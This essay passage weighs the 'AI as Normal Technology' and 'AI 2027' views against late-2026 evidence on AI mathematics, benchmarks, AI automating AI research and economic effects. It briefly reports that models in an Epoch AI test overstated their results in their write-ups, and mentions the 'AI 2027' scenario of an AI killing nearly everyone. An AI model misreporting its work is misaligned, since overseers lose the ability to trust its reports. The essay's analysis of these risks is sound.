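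The psychologist Steven Pinker is a more combative sceptic. In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026), he criticises the "race" ending of *AI 2027*, in which an AI cures most diseases and ends poverty before it kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. The story thus forecasts both utopia and doom, and Pinker describes it under the heading "Really? Really?" The blogger Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the scenario, thinks there is a chance of between one in five and one in three that AI will wipe out humanity. He had challenged Pinker to a public debate for money, but Pinker declined because he thinks such contests are a poor way to find the truth.

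Incredulity is weak evidence, because a story can sound absurd and still be possible. Pinker made a better argument in *Enlightenment Now* (2018). He wrote that people gain knowledge by forming explanations and testing them against reality, and that running a program faster is no substitute for the tests. Amodei and Narayanan both accept a version of this for medicine. But mathematics is an exception, because a computer can check a proof without any experiment, and AI has made its most impressive progress there.

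### What the two sides agreed on

In November 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint statement with Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen, who helped write *AI 2027*. The researcher Nicholas Carlini wrote the first draft after a workshop where participants looked for strong disagreements about the next few years and were surprised to find none.

In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, Kokotajlo, Larsen, Lifland, Narayanan and Kapoor agree that AI will be a normal technology until somebody builds strong AGI. They use the term for systems that learn, adapt, act on their own and work together at least as well as the best humans, while being faster and cheaper. They also agree that if somebody builds and deploys strong AGI within a decade, nothing about the result will be normal. Kokotajlo's median date for strong AGI was 2030, Larsen's 2033 and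 Lifland's 2035. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a laboratory can produce it without years of real-world feedback, and expect people to outperform the best AI at many jobs for at least 50 years.

So the two sides agree about what strong AGI would do but disagree about whether it is close. In a footnote, Narayanan and Kapoor admit their whole thesis might be wrong and that this becomes more likely if AI learns to improve itself without people.

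The five also expected that in early 2029 the world would "probably still look basically like it does today" and that AI systems would be unable to discover new science independently.

### Ability in late 2026

If mathematics counts as science, the second part of that forecast failed within a year. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars each. About 10,000 AI agents took 88 hours to prove that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) describes a dispute over whether OpenAI got the method from a mathematician's unpublished work, which affects who deserves credit but not whether the proof is valid.

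In November OpenAI released another AI-generated proof, about multiplying large grids of numbers called matrices. The obvious method for two n-by-n matrices takes about n³ steps, and decades of work had reduced this to about n^2.37. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4...* (Maier 2026) explains that the AI proved the best possible figure is n^2.25. Many researchers had expected n², so the AI can't simply have repeated what experts believed. According to *AI #196* (Mowshowitz 2026), Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, the same month. Anthropic has since used Claude to shorten the computer-checkable proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

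Broader measures have also risen. METR's November report put the best public models at tasks of up to 27 hours and found that this length is doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would grow tenfold in a year, to nearly seven working weeks. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one index, on which the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year. In its November *Epoch Brief* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, five points above the previous record, or about four months' gain at the usual rate. *AI #195* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra matches that score.

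The evidence for three of the six kinds of power distinguished earlier is much stronger now than when Narayanan and Kapoor wrote. AI matches or surpasses the best humans in some fields, it works for long stretches without direction, and companies can run thousands of copies of it. The evidence for generality has also grown, but by less. Most of these results come from mathematics and software, where a computer can quickly check an answer. Kapoor and colleagues see "a growing chasm" between such tasks and open-ended ones, which can't be scored automatically. But METR reports progress on tasks that are hard to score, so AI's progress on open-ended tasks may be delayed rather than limited.

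Narayanan and Kapoor could say that mathematics has turned out to be like chess. That would save their theory, but it would be a large concession, because mathematical research was not expected to resemble a game.

### Is AI improving AI?

An intelligence explosion requires AI to do AI research, and AI already does much of the coding. *AI Has Started Building AI* (2026), a programmer's blog post, reports Anthropic's figures that Claude writes over 80% of the company's production code and that each engineer produces about eight times as much code as two years earlier.

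Eight times as much code doesn't mean eight times as much progress. Let f be the share of research time that coding used to take, and k the factor by which AI speeds it up. The whole process then speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − f) + f / k)

If coding takes up half of research time and AI makes it eight times faster, research as a whole goes only about 1.8 times as fast. Even instant coding would only double the speed, because people would still have to choose the ideas and run the experiments. The joint statement makes the same general point, and Hanson made a similar one to Yudkowsky in 2008. But the limit disappears if AI also takes over the remaining steps, as *AI 2027* predicts.

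Epoch AI tested one of those steps in October 2026. For *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, it asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they hadn't seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully succeeding, but they already knew about the method, so their scores are weak evidence that they could have invented it.

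In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results.

AI speeds up AI research, which supports the weaker part of the premise. The evidence that it can replace the researchers is still poor, but the sample is small, with only one training method and two research questions. Oddly, AI can settle the Navier–Stokes problem but not devise a better way to train a model, probably because a proof can be checked step by step, while a new training method can be judged only after slow and expensive experiments. If so, Narayanan and Kapoor are right about the obstacle. Narayanan says he takes self-improvement seriously but isn't very worried about it.

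### Leverage over the economy

AI's effect on the economy is much harder to find than its effect on mathematics. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), the economist Jason Furman estimates that building data centres has raised US GDP by about 0.3%, or about 0.6% including the accompanying stock-market boom. Even this is the effect of spending money on AI, and construction raises GDP while it is under way even if nobody uses what is built. Furman calls the signs of higher productivity, which would come from using AI, "debatable and not large".

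The job figures are also mostly undramatic. HRD America reported that American unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, although hiring had stalled. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) reports that Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs since May 2023 that companies had attributed to AI. That is about 5,000 a month, while American employers normally lay off well over a million people a month.

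Counting layoffs may be the wrong way to measure AI's effect on jobs. Axios' *1m+ missing jobs* (2026) describes a study by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, which found 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than if the pre-Covid trend had continued. The gap comes from people companies never hired, and the researchers suggest AI as a possible cause. The decline began in April 2023, when AI was far weaker than it is now, so other causes probably explain some of it.

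Vinsel (2026), in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, says people are taking up generative AI "in the most normal way imaginable", and the economic figures so far are consistent with this. Forecasts of doom and utopia both assume that AI will have leverage, meaning that its intellectual abilities will let it do things like overthrow a government or abolish poverty. This is the part of the premise with the least support, since nobody has done either through an ability such as proving theorems.

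### One set of facts, two explanations

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted the current combination of high ability and little economic effect. On their view, companies are like factory owners who have bought electric motors but not yet rearranged their machines to make good use of them. But *AI 2027* predicted much the same for this point, because in its scenario AI transforms AI research before the rest of the economy. Both sides said in 2025 that the world of early 2029 would look familiar, so today's modest economic figures are not evidence for one view over the other.

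They do make different predictions about other things:

| What to watch | If slow adoption is the explanation | If AI is at an early stage of an explosion |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of AI progress once AI does nearly all the coding | Rises somewhat, then some other step holds it back | Rises severalfold within a year or two |
| AI's attempts to invent new training methods | Keep falling well short of people's | Match people's, then beat them |
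| Forecasting contests against professional teams | Stay close to a tie | AI pulls clearly ahead |
| People whose tasks AI takes over | Move to specifying and supervising AI's work | Find that AI does that better too |
| Productivity | Climbs over decades as firms reorganise | Jumps once AI can do whole jobs |

The forecasting row is the weakest of these, since AI could reach a limit in forecasting and still transform everything else. The second row is probably the most useful, because Epoch AI can repeat its test whenever people devise a method the newest models haven't seen.

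Slow adoption isn't inevitable, either. Kapoor and colleagues themselves want to remove some of the obstacles, for instance by studying whether computer simulation could shorten clinical trials. If they succeed, AI will change medicine faster than their theory would otherwise imply.

Productivity figures would probably be the last evidence to settle the argument. If the *AI 2027* group is right, they would settle it only after strong AGI existed. The earliest signs would appear inside a few AI companies, which could keep them secret. The five-author joint statement says that a secret intelligence explosion would be dangerous and that governments should watch for one.
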